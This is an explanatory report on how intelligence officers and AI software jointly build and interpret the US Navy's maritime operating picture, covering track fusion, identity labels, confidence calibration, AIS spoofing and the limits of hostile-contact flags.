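# Human-Machine Teaming in Naval Intelligence Analysis

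## The analyst, the contact and the shared operating picture

In human-machine teaming for naval intelligence analysis, intelligence officers and AI software work together to find out which vessels, aircraft and submarines are in an area, and which threaten friendly forces. Software combines reports from many sensors into a map. It also raises flags, which are automatic alerts that something on the map may be hostile or otherwise deserves attention. An assistant, software built on a large language model (the technology behind chatbots), answers questions about the map in ordinary language. The officer decides what to believe and what to tell the commander. Most of the public evidence is American, though some basic definitions come from NATO and one of the fuller studies is half British.

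### The officer on watch

A US Navy fleet commander directs operations from a maritime operations center, a term that covers both the headquarters staff and the facility where it works. According to the U.S. Naval War College's *Maritime Staff Reference Guide* (2025), the center borrows all its people from the fleet's permanent directorates, such as intelligence, operations and logistics. Intelligence officers sit together in one team, often on a watch floor that runs day and night. A separate team, current operations, maintains the shared map and reports to the commander.

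The intelligence officer on watch works from several kinds of input. Radar gives an object's position and movement, but not its name. Satellite imagery shows a vessel's size and shape when the satellite passed over. Intercepted emissions, such as the signal from a ship's own radar, can indicate a type of ship and a direction. Ships broadcast their name, position, course and speed by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), but a crew can switch it off or enter false details. Written reports come from ships, aircraft, human sources and watches ashore. At one of these watches, the Office of Naval Intelligence tracks merchant shipping around the clock and supplies positions to the fleet.

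The officer sends on much less than comes in. The officer may warn that a vessel looks dangerous, or answer one of the commander's priority intelligence requirements, the questions that determine where scarce intelligence effort goes. If the evidence is too thin, the officer can send another organization a request for information. *MOC Intelligence Professionals Enable Decision Advantage for the High-End Fight* (Smith, 2025) also lists support for targeting and assessments of what an attack achieved. Working groups from across the staff then compare possible courses of action and recommend one, and the commander decides whether to fire, move, protect or resupply.

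Smith stood this watch at the Fifth Fleet's center in 2020 and 2021 and now works on the Navy project that promotes such centers, so he has reason to rate their intelligence work highly. But his account of who does what agrees with the War College's. Under this division of work, an intelligence officer's mistake reaches the commander inside other people's recommendations, where its origin may be hard to see.

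Aboard a warship, the combat information center collects, processes, displays and evaluates tactical information and passes it to the people in command, according to the U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training*, an older instructional text. The U.S. Navy's *Navy Enlisted Occupational Standard for Operations Specialist (OS)* (2026) specifies that operations specialists, who are enlisted sailors, maintain the displays. The intelligence officer interprets what the displays show, so analysts afloat, like those ashore, contribute to a display that someone else maintains. An aircraft carrier has a separate center for this interpretation, which the Naval Reserve Intelligence Program's *Ready-for-Sea Modular Course & Handbook* (1999) used as its teaching example for reservists going to sea.

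### From contact to picture

A contact is a possible vessel, aircraft or submarine detected by a sensor or described in a report. It can turn out to be a buoy, a patch of rough sea or two fishing boats lying close together.

A track is the stored record of one contact over time, with its position, course, speed, identity label and sources. The Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2014), a standard for the symbols on US military displays, defines it more narrowly as a series of related contacts on a display. A program or an operator has to judge which contacts are related. If either joins a radar return from one ship at 09:00 with an AIS message from another at 09:10, the track describes a vessel that does not exist.

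The common operational picture ("the picture" for short) is a map display that shows friendly, neutral, unknown and hostile forces to several headquarters or ships at once. The U.S. Naval War College defines it more generally as "a single identical display of relevant information" that more than one command shares. Because the display is identical, a staff ashore and a captain at sea can discuss the same track without first establishing which one they mean, but any error in a track also appears on every screen.

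In practice, an identical picture is an aim. Rear Admiral Susan BryerJoyner, a director of warfighting integration on the Navy staff, described the conditions as "disconnected, intermittent and limited" in GovCIO Media's *Inside the Navy's Push for Resilient, AI-Enabled Command Centers* (2026). The Navy's remedy is to keep computers and data on site so that a center can keep working if it loses its satellite link, though its copy of the picture would become increasingly out of date.

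Complaints about the picture predate the current enthusiasm for AI. In 2018, the U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Intel Must Do Ocean Surveillance Better* criticized the "spotty accuracy and incompleteness" of what fleet commanders were seeing. It blamed years of land wars, when no one challenged American control of the sea and intelligence on shipping became a secondary concern. Software that now uses the picture to raise flags or answer questions can give wrong or incomplete results if the picture has the same faults.

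Before a symbol on the map can support a decision, somebody has to answer four questions, and confidence in one answer does not carry over to the next. Take a radar return that moves steadily at 14 knots:

- **Detection:** is anything there? A steady return over several minutes suggests so.
- **Classification:** what type of thing is it? Its length in a satellite image suggests a tanker.
- **Identification:** which vessel is it? An AIS name that matches the image and the ship's known route points to one particular tanker.
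- **Intent:** what is its crew trying to do? It has turned toward a warship, perhaps to attack, perhaps to avoid a sandbank.

Sensors provide fairly direct evidence about the first three. No sensor measures intent, so an analyst has to infer it from behavior, context and whatever people have said or written. That inference can be wrong even when the data on everything else are excellent.

Military symbols partly reflect these distinctions. In the Department of Defense standard, an icon at the center of the symbol represents the object, a frame around it shows whose side it is on, and text outside the frame adds details. The standard also includes ways to show uncertainty, such as an ellipse around a doubtful position or a circle marking the farthest a contact could have traveled. Without an ellipse, a contact's position may look more certain than the evidence warrants.

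### Identity labels

Each track carries an identity label, a category that is probably the first thing an officer reads on a crowded display. The 2014 standard takes most of its definitions from a NATO agreement, STANAG 1241, so allied navies can draw on a common vocabulary. The Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2022) has since replaced that edition. The examples below are invented.

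| Label | Meaning in the 2014 standard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | The track has not yet gone through the identification process | A radar return that appeared a minute ago |
| Unknown | Someone has evaluated the track but has not identified it | A vessel with no AIS signal and no usable image |
| Assumed friend | Characteristics, behavior or origin support an assumption that it is a friend | A patrol boat leaving an allied naval base |
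| Friend | It belongs to a declared, presumed or recognized friendly nation, faction or group | An allied frigate that has reported its position |
| Neutral | Evidence indicates that it neither supports nor opposes friendly forces | A container ship on its usual route |
| Suspect | Characteristics, behavior, origin or nationality make it potentially hostile | A trawler that has followed a warship for hours |
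| Hostile | Characteristics, behavior or origin indicate a threat to friendly forces | A missile boat closing on a convoy after attacking another ship |

"Pending" and "unknown" are easy to confuse, which can waste an analyst's time on a busy watch. A pending track is one that nobody has assessed, while an unknown track is one that somebody has assessed without reaching an answer. A second look at the same data may well not help with an unknown track, so the analyst needs new data.

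The labels also don't depend on knowing which particular ship a track represents. An analyst who knows a tanker's name, owner and last port can still label it suspect, and a vessel that opens fire is hostile even if no one can name it. A ship can also be suspect while behaving normally. The standard uses the term "traveler" for a suspect surface track that follows a recognized route. A few labels describe pretence, such as "faker", which means a friendly track acting as a hostile one in an exercise. An officer or a program needs this information before reacting to the track.

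A hostile label on a display records a judgment about the track, not permission to use force. The Department of Defense standard's definition of "hostile" states that the designation "does not necessarily imply clearance to engage". Permission depends on the rules of engagement and on the commander who applies them to the case. These rules are directives in which a competent military authority sets out when, and within what limits, forces may start or continue fighting.

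A convoy shows why a track's label has to stay separate from the assessment of the situation around it. The U.S. Naval War College defines protection of shipping as the use of proportionate force, when necessary, to protect US-flagged vessels, US citizens aboard any vessel, and their property against unlawful violence. Whether force is necessary, how much is proportionate and whose ship is in danger all depend on the situation. A boat labeled hostile might call for a radio warning in one case and gunfire in another, even at the same distance.

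### What makes it a team

*Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) defines teaming as a process in which a feedback loop between a human and a machine changes the behavior of both. The study was a joint project of the Royal United Services Institute in London and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American nonprofit. It contrasts teaming with the use of artillery, where gunners know what the gun does and can predict the outcome, and the gun generates no information that they have to take into account.

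Kaushal and colleagues use "teaming" only for tasks in physical space, such as flying a drone with a human operator, and call help with thinking and deciding "human-machine collaboration". The US Navy's leaders use "teaming" more broadly, to include decision support for a commander. The broader usage suits intelligence work better. In that sense, human-machine teaming means that a person and a software system work on the same task and what each does changes what the other does next.

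An analyst who looks up a ship by name in a register is using a tool. In teaming, the analyst and the software each change what the other does. For example, the software flags a ship that has stopped in an odd place, and the analyst finds that its engine has failed and rejects the flag, giving that reason. The software then lowers the ship's priority and searches for other vessels that might be drifting. When an analyst supervises an autonomous system, the software selects which contacts to investigate, sends a drone to photograph each one and updates the tracks. The analyst watches and steps in if something goes wrong, but the work would continue if the analyst left.

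The boundaries are not sharp. Kaushal and colleagues describe a fully autonomous system as one that makes decisions with no human intervention after it is designed and started, but they accept that a team may contain autonomous parts. The National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019) distinguishes automation from autonomy by flexibility. An automated machine completes a set task predictably, whereas an autonomous one can use experience and sensor input to choose what to do in a situation that is new to it. The survey's committee preferred "semiautonomous" for intelligence analysis, to stress that people remain essential to critical decisions.

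The same survey described how an analyst's work might change. Traditionally, the analyst designs the searches, filters the results and has time to consider only a few of the questions they raise. AI agents would learn from many analysts' searches, suggest material and improve from their ratings. The analyst and the agents would form hypotheses together, and the agents would then search all the available data for evidence for and against them. The agents would also draft the report for the analyst to review. This was a research agenda in 2019. Language models have since made parts of it common, especially drafting, but a system that drafts fluently does not necessarily search thoroughly for contrary evidence.

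Kaushal and colleagues justify teaming on the grounds that people are generally better at tasks that depend on context and the relations between things, while machines are better at tasks that require volume, speed, precision and repetition. That was a reasonable summary in January 2024, but language models have improved so much since then that it is now better to test this division task by task than to use it as a rule for assigning work. The feedback loop is also worth testing, because software that doesn't change when an analyst rejects a flag is only an alert system on a map, even if the supplier calls it something else.

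### Why the US Navy wants AI in these centers

Navy leaders give two main reasons for using AI: too much data and too little time. In January 2025, Vice Admiral Karl Thomas, then director of naval intelligence, said that more sensors meant more material to process, interpret and distribute, and that the volume was "kicking my butt in some areas" (Nextgov, *Navy ops centers need AI to sift through troves of intel data*, 2025). He said AI might spare officers from cognitive overload if its data was trustworthy and curated.

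Thomas thought the hardest part was combining the sources, which meant deciding which to trust most when they disagree and then keeping a target's position up to date over the long ranges at which modern weapons fire. A ship's position from twenty minutes ago is of limited use to a missile crew. Much of this requires judgment with or without AI, and software that ranks sources has to include somebody's judgment about which to trust.

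Smith wants the Navy to adopt more AI to speed up analysis. In a war with a capable opponent, he writes, the aim is to make better-informed decisions faster than the enemy commander. He also expects such a war to add to the centers' work, because they would have to fill intelligence gaps for ships that have lost their communications. The Navy's 2024 plan, which he quotes, called for all fleet headquarters to have certified centers by 2027, beginning in the Pacific.

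By April 2026 the ambition had widened. Taylor (2026), in *U.S. Navy embedding AI into Maritime Operations Centers, admiral says*, reported that Vice Admiral Mike Vernazza, commander of Naval Information Forces, told a conference that AI in the centers would create "a powerful human-machine team". The team would anticipate an adversary's actions and recommend the best response, helping commanders to decide "at the speed of war". At the same event, according to GovCIO Media, BryerJoyner named three uses that were already active: making sense of large amounts of data, generating courses of action, and exchanging data directly between machines so that sequences of events run automatically. She also asked people to talk more precisely about AI in the centers, which seems fair, since those three uses carry quite different risks. A poor summary wastes an analyst's time, whereas an automatic sequence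 can pass an error along before anyone has read it.

These statements of purpose come from officers responsible for the program, most of them speaking at conferences, and none of the statements includes an error rate or a count of hours saved. The centers also differ from one another. Seapower (2025) reported Thomas's view that each had been purpose-built for its fleet commander, which made them hard to coordinate. Good results in one center may therefore not carry over to another.

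The two reasons, too much data and the need for speed, also conflict more than the speeches suggest. Software that sorts the data can give an analyst back the time to examine the few contacts that matter, but a commander who needs speed may want to use that time to decide sooner. An analyst who has less time per contact than before will rely more on the software's flag, which increases the risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output despite available evidence against it.

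### An invented watch

In an invented example, a US fleet's maritime operations center is watching a busy strait. The countries on its shores are at peace with the United States, but relations with one of them are bad, and that country's navy keeps small, fast attack boats nearby. The shared operating picture holds 2,000 contacts: tankers, container ships, ferries, aircraft, patrol craft and many fishing boats. During the night, a convoy of four US-flagged merchant ships and two escorting warships will pass through. The commander's priority intelligence requirement is to know which contacts could attack the convoy.

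One analyst is on watch for eight hours with one assistant to answer questions, while other software maintains the tracks and raises flags. Divided evenly, the shift allows a little over 14 seconds per contact, without breaks or second looks. That is about enough time to read a contact's label but far too little to check it, so something other than the analyst will have to determine which contacts get attention.

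At 02:10 a flag appears on a contact 12 nautical miles ahead of the convoy. Radar shows a small object moving at 24 knots straight toward the merchant ships, which are making 12 knots. There is no AIS signal or recent satellite image, and the track is labeled "unknown". If neither the contact nor the convoy changes course or speed, they will meet in 20 minutes. The contact could be an attack boat, a smuggler, or a fisherman heading home with his transponder off. The analyst asks the assistant what is known about it and has to decide what to tell current operations.

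## How software builds the picture

Software produced the symbol that appeared ahead of the convoy at 02:10 in six steps. It detected something in a sensor's data, matched the detection to a track or opened a new one, estimated position and motion, classified the vessel, combined the evidence about its identity, and drew the result on the map. Engineers call this process data fusion when it uses several sources. Each step builds on the previous step's output, so an early mistake tends to look like an ordinary fact about a ship by the time an analyst sees it.

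### Detection

A radar picks up echoes from waves and rain as well as from hulls. Its software typically divides the sea into small cells and reports a detection when the echo from one cell is much stronger than the echoes around it. Raising the threshold for a detection reduces false contacts but causes the software to miss more small boats.

Suppose a radar checks 100,000 cells every three seconds, and noise crosses the threshold in one cell out of 100,000. That makes one false detection per sweep on average, or 1,200 an hour, which is far too many to show anyone. So the software waits for confirmation, such as three detections from the same cell in five sweeps. Random noise almost never meets that test, but waves breaking over a shoal can, because the same patch of water keeps producing the same echo.

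A computer-vision model, a program trained on many example images to find objects, searches satellite and drone images. It draws a box around each possible vessel and attaches a type and a score. An analyst can reject a false box but has nothing on the map to question when the model misses a boat.

### Matching detections to tracks

When a new detection arrives, the software checks whether it belongs to an existing track. It projects each track forward to the time of the detection and searches an area, called a gate, around the predicted position. A tanker making 12 knots should be 2 nautical miles farther along its course after ten minutes. If the combined error in the prediction and the measurement is typically half a mile, the gate might extend three times that distance, or a mile and a half, from the predicted position.

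A detection outside every gate starts a new track. If it falls inside several gates, the software compares the distances, usually after dividing each by the typical error for that track. A miss of one mile counts as 2 for the tanker (1 ÷ 0.5) but as 0.5 for a track with a typical error of two miles (1 ÷ 2). The software can therefore assign an uncertain track detections that belong to its neighbors, unless it includes a penalty for uncertainty.

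Gates that are too small create duplicate tracks, because a detection of a known vessel falls outside its gate and the analyst sees two boats instead of one. Badly aligned sensors have the same effect. At 30 miles, a two-degree error in a radar's bearing puts a contact about a mile to one side of its true position, where it may not match another ship's report. Gates that are too large merge two ships into one. In the strait, an attack boat running close behind a ferry could be absorbed into the ferry's track and appear only under the ferry's AIS name. This is probably worse for the convoy than a duplicate, which may at least prompt someone to ask a question.

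More careful software keeps several possible matchings open and uses later detections to choose between them, which helps when two vessels cross paths. In crowded water, though, the number of combinations grows so fast that the software has to discard most of them, and it sometimes discards the right one.

### Position and motion

The position on the map is an estimate. Many trackers calculate it with a Kalman filter, a method that weighs a prediction against a new measurement according to how precise each is:

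new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), where K = P ÷ (P + R)

P is the variance of the prediction (the square of its typical error) and R is the variance of the measurement. Suppose the filter predicts that a boat is 10 miles away, give or take 0.4, and the radar measures 10.5 miles, give or take 0.2. K is then 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.04), or 0.8. The new estimate is 10.4 miles, with a typical error of about 0.18 miles, which is smaller than the error of either input.

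This works as long as the assumptions hold. A filter designed for a steady course will lag behind a boat that turns sharply. If its designers set P too low, K is too small and radar measurements barely change the estimate.

When detections stop, uncertainty about a contact's position grows quickly. A boat that can make 24 knots may be anywhere within 8 miles of its last position after 20 minutes, an area of about 200 square miles. After 40 minutes, the area is about 800 square miles. The display may keep moving the symbol along the boat's last course, so a stale position looks the same as a fresh one unless the symbol shows when a sensor last detected the contact.

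### Classification

A computer-vision model classifies a vessel by comparing it with the types in its training images. A model that has to choose from a fixed list will assign a new kind of drone boat to whichever known type it most resembles, sometimes with a high confidence score. Software can also classify by length, speed or radar emissions, but different types of vessel can share any of these. Many fishing boats and patrol boats are about the same length, and different kinds of merchant ships carry the same commercial radar.

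A wrong identity label can stay on a track after the evidence no longer supports it. For example, an analyst might label a track neutral at 20:00 because the contact's AIS message describes it as a fishing boat. At 02:00 the boat leaves the fishing grounds at 24 knots. The track is still labeled neutral because nobody has had a reason to review it, and a busy analyst who notices the speed may assume the boat is hurrying home. If a tracker then joins another vessel's detections to that track, that vessel is labeled neutral too. Storing the time and evidence with each label makes these errors easier to catch, as does a rule that triggers a review when a contact's behavior no longer fits its label.

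### Combining evidence about identity

Identifying a contact usually depends on several weak clues, and the standard way to combine them is Bayes' rule. The rule starts with the prior odds, which are the odds that the contact is a particular vessel before the new evidence, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each clue. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the clue is if the contact is that vessel than if it is not.

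Suppose a fleet is searching for one warship, and the prior probability that a given contact is that warship is 1 in 200, or odds of 1 to 199. An image match has a likelihood ratio of 20, which might mean that the image model reports a match for 80% of pictures of the warship and 4% of pictures of other vessels. The match raises the odds to 20 to 199, a probability of about 9%. The probability is still low because a 4% error rate among 199 other vessels yields about eight false matches, and there is only one warship.

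Then a report arrives that the contact's radar emissions match the warship's, with a likelihood ratio of 30. If the two clues are independent, the odds become 600 to 199, or about 75%. At that level a commander might well send an aircraft.

But the emissions report may not be a separate observation. The watch that wrote it may have received an ambiguous signal, read the image report and settled on the warship for that reason. If the second report only repeats the first, it adds nothing and the probability is still about 9%. Software that multiplies by 30 anyway counts the same evidence twice. If the signal was genuine but the image influenced its interpretation, the second report might warrant a ratio of 5, which gives about 33%. All these figures also depend on the prior. If the warship could equally be any of the 2,000 contacts in the strait, even two independent matches bring the probability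 to only 23%.

Double counting is hard to see because two reports from the same source can have different formats, authors and times. The main defense is provenance, the recorded chain from a statement back to the sensor, report or person it came from. With complete provenance, software can find that two reports share a source and count that source once. Where the chain is missing, engineers can combine position estimates with a method called covariance intersection, which gives a result no more precise than the inputs justify, however much they overlap. For a single number such as range, it keeps the more precise of the two estimates. The method discards information whenever the sources are independent.

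### Displaying the result

The last step turns all of this into a symbol. A map of 2,000 contacts has no room for every probability and time stamp, so designers leave most of them out, and a contact with a 75% identification can look identical to one with 99%. Filters add another error, because an analyst who hides neutral tracks to clear the screen also hides every hostile vessel mislabeled as neutral.

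### Maven Smart System

The best-documented system that assembles such a picture today is Maven Smart System, which the data-integration company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the fullest public account, based on demonstrations, press reports, a recent book by Katrina Manson and unpublished Palantir documents. It describes a single map interface to drone video, satellite radar, ground radar, signals intelligence and written documents. Manson reports that the version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

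Much of the software's benefit comes from gathering data. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analyzing it. The figure sounds more like an impression than a measurement, but the problem was real. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its imagery.

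Some of Maven Smart System's detections come from computer-vision models in the wider Maven program. These models find possible targets in satellite images and drone video, and the platform shows each one in a yellow box. CSIS reports that human analysts remain responsible for validating the labels. It calls the process quick and straightforward, but gives no figure for how often analysts reject a label or how long they spend on one. An analyst who confirms that a box contains a patrol boat has checked only the label, and the platform may still have attached the box to the wrong track.

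Several of the more impressive claims about Maven come from Palantir or from officials who run the program. Palantir's documents describe "a live, synchronized view of the Battlespace". In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems. He also says that commanders who once waited hours for new satellite images now receive them in minutes, with targets already detected. If he is right about the timing, the gain at sea would be large. A 24-knot boat could be 72 nautical miles from its position in a three-hour-old image, but only 2 nautical miles from its position in a five-minute-old one.

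However, faster images are not evidence that the detections in them are correct. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its strongest evidence is about staffing. In Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people performed as well as a 2003 Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. The public accounts include no rate of duplicate, merged or mislabeled tracks, and no description of how the platform matches detections to tracks at sea.

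The number of Maven users is also uncertain. CSIS estimates roughly 80,000, based on a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. But in August 2025 Vice Admiral Thomas put the number at just over 17,000 across all combatant commands and fleets, according to Station HYPO's *4 Information Warfare Updates From Navy Vice Adm Karl Thomas* (2025). At Palantir's claimed rate, it would have been about 28,000 by then.

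Use at sea has clearly spread, whatever the total. GovCon Wire's *Navy Seeks Small Companies for Maven Smart System Data Accessibility Effort* (2025) reported that Thomas said in the same month that "everyone" was using Maven, which made it more pressing for the Navy to keep them all on one operating picture. He also wanted to prevent any one vendor from locking up the data. By September 2026, every US combatant command was using the system. An October 1 agreement opened it to all Marine commands on any network they may use, according to Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026). Previously, only certain units had it, and only on a secret-level network. About 5,500 Marines had used it in a single month that summer. Still, Taylor's account of Navy leaders' remarks in April 2026 about their plans for AI in maritime operations centers did not mention Maven, so it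 is hard to say how much of a fleet's picture depends on it.

Terrill adds that the Marines have replaced their manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. This saves work, but it could lead to double counting. If a unit writes a report from what it sees on the map, and the platform later takes in that report as a source, the report will seem to be independent confirmation unless its provenance shows that it came from the map.

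The Coast Guard also has plans for Maven and for Coastal Sentinel, a network that would join the service's existing sensors into one real-time map (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). The Coast Guard's website says Coastal Sentinel "spots threats instantly", but this is still an ambition, because the first phase of development is only due to start in fiscal 2027, in San Diego.

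NATO runs its own version of Maven on its own servers. Rozouvan (2026), in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, reports that the system reached full operating capability on June 22, 2026, with accreditation for classified networks and more than 50 applications built during 2025. NATO (2026) uses a narrower phrase, "full technical operational capability", which seems the safer description. NATO says it tested the system extensively, but the only test its officials described in any detail concerned "automated scripting and opposition forces responses". These functions help to run an exercise, so testing them reveals little about the accuracy of a map. Janes quotes an official who urged care over "pouring data in and pulling data out".

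NATO also has a more specifically maritime system, MAINSAIL. It combines data from several sources and uses AI to help operators assess activity near undersea cables and pipelines, according to The Brussels Times' *UK defence innovation takes centre stage during high-level NATO visit*. NATO's Military Committee discussed the system during a visit to Britain in November 2026.

### Track confidence and calibration

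A track confidence score expresses how likely a track's information about a contact is to be correct. In May 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, sought proposals for software that would produce such scores for the Navy, under a program called Situational Awareness by Intelligent Learning Systems, or SAILS. According to DefenseScoop's *DIU helping Navy get new AI capabilities for maritime operations centers*, the software was to combine intelligence reports, satellite data and the output of existing picture tools, score each track, and alert users when a score crossed a threshold. It was also to recommend where to send satellites, aircraft and ships, taking into account bandwidth, geography, sensor reliability and the availability of people on watch.

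Responses were due by June 6, 2025. No award or test result appears to have become public since, so SAILS is evidence only of what the Navy thought its centers lacked in 2025.

Scores are calibrated when they match how often the tracks turn out to be right. Of all the tracks that receive 0.8, for example, about 80% should be correct. To test this, an evaluator collects a large number of scored tracks and establishes the truth about each from evidence that the software did not use. The evaluator then groups the tracks by score and compares each group's average score with the share that was correct. If 500 tracks have scores near 0.9 and only 350 (70%) are correct, the software is overconfident. Double counting causes this fault, and in the warship example it turns a 9% chance into a score of 0.75.

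The groups have to be large. If 20 tracks have a score of 0.8, an evaluator should expect 16 correct ones, but even perfectly calibrated software will get 13 or fewer about 9% of the time. Scores also need to separate good tracks from bad. Software that gave every contact in the search a 1-in-200 chance of being the warship would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help an analyst find it. Evaluators often add the Brier score, the average squared difference between each score and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), which accounts for both qualities.

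Establishing the truth is the harder problem at sea. A container ship's identity is easy to confirm when it docks the next morning, but the identity of a vessel that was trying not to be found is much harder to confirm. In a hypothetical test, software identifies 1,000 tracks, each with a score of 0.9. Cooperative merchant ships account for 900 of the tracks, and 873 of those identifications are correct. The other 100 tracks belong to vessels that hide or mislead, and 27 of those identifications are correct. Because 900 of the 1,000 identifications are correct overall, the scores look perfectly calibrated, yet nearly three in four identifications are wrong for the vessels that matter most to an intelligence officer. A useful test has to report results for such groups separately.

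A single score can also hide which claim it covers. Radar may fix a track's position to within a hundred yards while its identity rests on one poor photograph, and averaging the two gives a number that describes neither. Separate scores for position, type and identity would be less misleading but would make the screen more crowded. The attributes DefenseScoop lists include a decision process that users can interpret and a way for them to adjust the models' factors and constraints in ordinary language, but no required level of calibration. If an adjustment during a watch changed how the software calculated its scores, an earlier calibration test would no longer apply.

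### False positions and jamming

The errors described so far arise without deception, but a crew can also falsify its AIS messages. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. Navy, Quad partners move to ‘fingerprint’ dark fleets in the Pacific*, describes software that makes a ship in one part of an ocean appear to be at anchor off a distant coast. Smugglers and illegal fishing crews used such methods first, and states now also use them to evade sanctions, run blockades or sabotage undersea cables.

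Satellite navigation creates a different problem, because a crew can broadcast a false position without knowing it. AIS normally takes its position from the ship's satellite-navigation receiver. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, so the receiver loses its position or produces a poor one. Spoofing imitates the signals, so the receiver calculates a precise but false position.

On June 17, 2025, the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided and caught fire near the Strait of Hormuz during a period of heavy interference with satellite navigation. The United Arab Emirates' energy ministry attributed the collision to a navigational misjudgment by one of the vessels, so interference has not been established as the cause. Two days before the collision, ship-tracking data had placed Front Eagle on land in Iran. That error was obvious, but the same shift in open water would have added a plausible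 false track to the picture.

False positions cause several of the errors described above. If a ship's broadcast position jumps 60 miles in ten minutes, the implied speed is 360 knots and software can reject the new position. If the false position drifts away slowly, each new message falls inside the gate and the track follows it. If radar still detects the real ship, the software then opens a second track, which has no name and appears to be a vessel with its AIS switched off. The false position may also pass close enough to another ship for the tracker to merge the two.

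Extra AIS receivers don't help much, because a satellite, a shore station and a patrol aircraft may all pick up the same false message. Software that treats these as three agreeing reports has again counted one source three times. A sensor that doesn't depend on the broadcast is more useful. In September 2026 Vantor, formerly Maxar, announced a contract from the Navy's information warfare center in the Pacific for a product called Maritime Sentry, which several of the center's regional partners will also use. It combines AIS with satellite radar and optical images, and records distinguishing features of each hull to recognize the vessel later. Nearly all the details come from a Vantor executive, and Vincent's report includes no test of how often the recognition is right. The principle is sound, but satellites pass only at intervals, and a dark vessel can travel a long way between two images.

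Jamming can also corrupt a friendly ship's own reports. A radar measures range and bearing from the ship that carries it, so the software needs that ship's position to put a contact on a shared map. If the ship's navigation is off by two miles, every contact it reports will be off by two miles in the same direction. Its tracks will look consistent with one another, but vessels that other ships are also tracking will appear twice. Warships carry inertial navigation, which measures their own motion without an outside signal and limits the error for a time. An operator can also check the radar against a fixed landmark. If a lighthouse appears two miles inland, the ship's position is probably wrong.

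## What a hostile-contact flag means

Once a track exists, software can test it against a rule and flag it if it matches. The flag at 02:10 drew the analyst's attention to one contact out of 2,000, which is useful in itself. But different rules test for different things, and the red border around a symbol looks the same whichever rule triggered it.

### Four kinds of flag

Some flags report unusual behavior, meaning that a track departs from what vessels normally do in that place. *Redefining Maritime Anomaly Detection via Equation-Grounded Synthetic Anomalies* (Hwang, Seo and colleagues, 2026) takes a list of five such behaviors from earlier research: leaving a standard route, unexpected AIS activity, an unexpected port arrival, a close approach to another vessel, and entry into a restricted or abnormal area. Unusual behavior and dangerous behavior don't always coincide. When the researchers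 planted near-collisions in real Australian ship tracks, the statistically rarest 5% of positions contained about 4% of the near-collisions, which is about what a random 5% would contain.

Other flags mean that the software has matched a contact to a known vessel. It compares an image, a radar emission or an AIS name with a list of vessels the fleet wants to find. The flag is wrong when the contact is a different vessel that looks the same, and even a correct flag doesn't show what the crew is about to do.

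A predicted threat is an estimate of what a contact may do next, based on its speed, heading, range and past behavior. The US Navy wants software that makes such estimates for its Maritime Targeting Cell, which combines data from satellites and other sensors. In a research topic posted by G2Xchange, a site that follows government contracts, the Navy asks for AI that assigns every tracked object a priority based on its predicted activity and its "pattern of life", or habits.

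Finally, a flag may appear because someone has already labeled the track suspect or hostile. Such a flag adds no new evidence, so an analyst who treats it as confirming the label counts the same judgment twice.

Three invented vessels in the strait show how far the four can diverge:

| Flag | Fishing boat that switches off its AIS | Foreign warship on a routine passage | Merchant ship broadcasting a false identity |
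|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual behavior | Yes, because the signal stopped | No, because it makes this trip every month | No, if the false name suits the route |
| Match to a known vessel | No | Yes | Only if an image or emission reveals the real ship |
| Predicted threat | Only if it heads for the convoy | Possibly, because its weapons can reach the convoy | Probably not |
| Label already assigned | None, if its label is still "neutral" | Yes, if someone has labeled it "suspect" | None, because the false name earned it a "neutral" label |

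None of these crews is attacking anyone, yet each vessel could meet the criteria for a flag. The fishing boat's silence may not even be deliberate. Grimm, Jongman and colleagues (2026) note in *Pairing AIS with RF* that long gaps in AIS data can come from poor reception or faulty equipment. In the US coastal data they examined, 75% of fishing vessels used a class of transponder that transmits less often than the one on cargo ships. Deliberate deception often has a commercial motive. The same paper describes a Malaysian-flagged tanker that falsified its position in 2023 to hide that it was loading Iranian oil, which is a serious matter for sanctions officers but does not endanger a convoy.

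A flag that comes with its reason, such as "AIS silent for 40 minutes", at least tells the analyst what to check.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A hostile-contact flag is easiest to evaluate when it means only that the contact is hostile. Flagging a hostile contact is then a hit, and not flagging it is a miss. Flagging a contact that isn't hostile is a false alarm, and not flagging it is a correct rejection.

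Most detectors give each contact a score and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more hostile contacts but also produces more false alarms, as it does with radar. Only a better detector or better data can improve one without making the other worse.

Suppose that 10 of the 2,000 contacts in the strait are hostile, and that the detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 9 of the 10 hostile contacts and about 40 of the 1,990 others. The analyst sees about 49 flags, of which 9, or about 18%, are correct.

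Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 199 by the likelihood ratio of 45 (90% ÷ 2%) produces posterior odds of 45 to 199.

With a stricter threshold, the detector might catch 70% of the hostile contacts and wrongly flag 0.2% of the others. It would then raise about 11 flags, 7 of them correct (64%), but miss three hostile vessels.

These percentages apply only to this strait on this night, because they depend on how many of the contacts are hostile. If war broke out and 100 of the 2,000 contacts were hostile, the same detector at the looser threshold would produce about 128 flags, and 70% of them would be correct. With only one hostile contact, about 2% of its flags would be correct.

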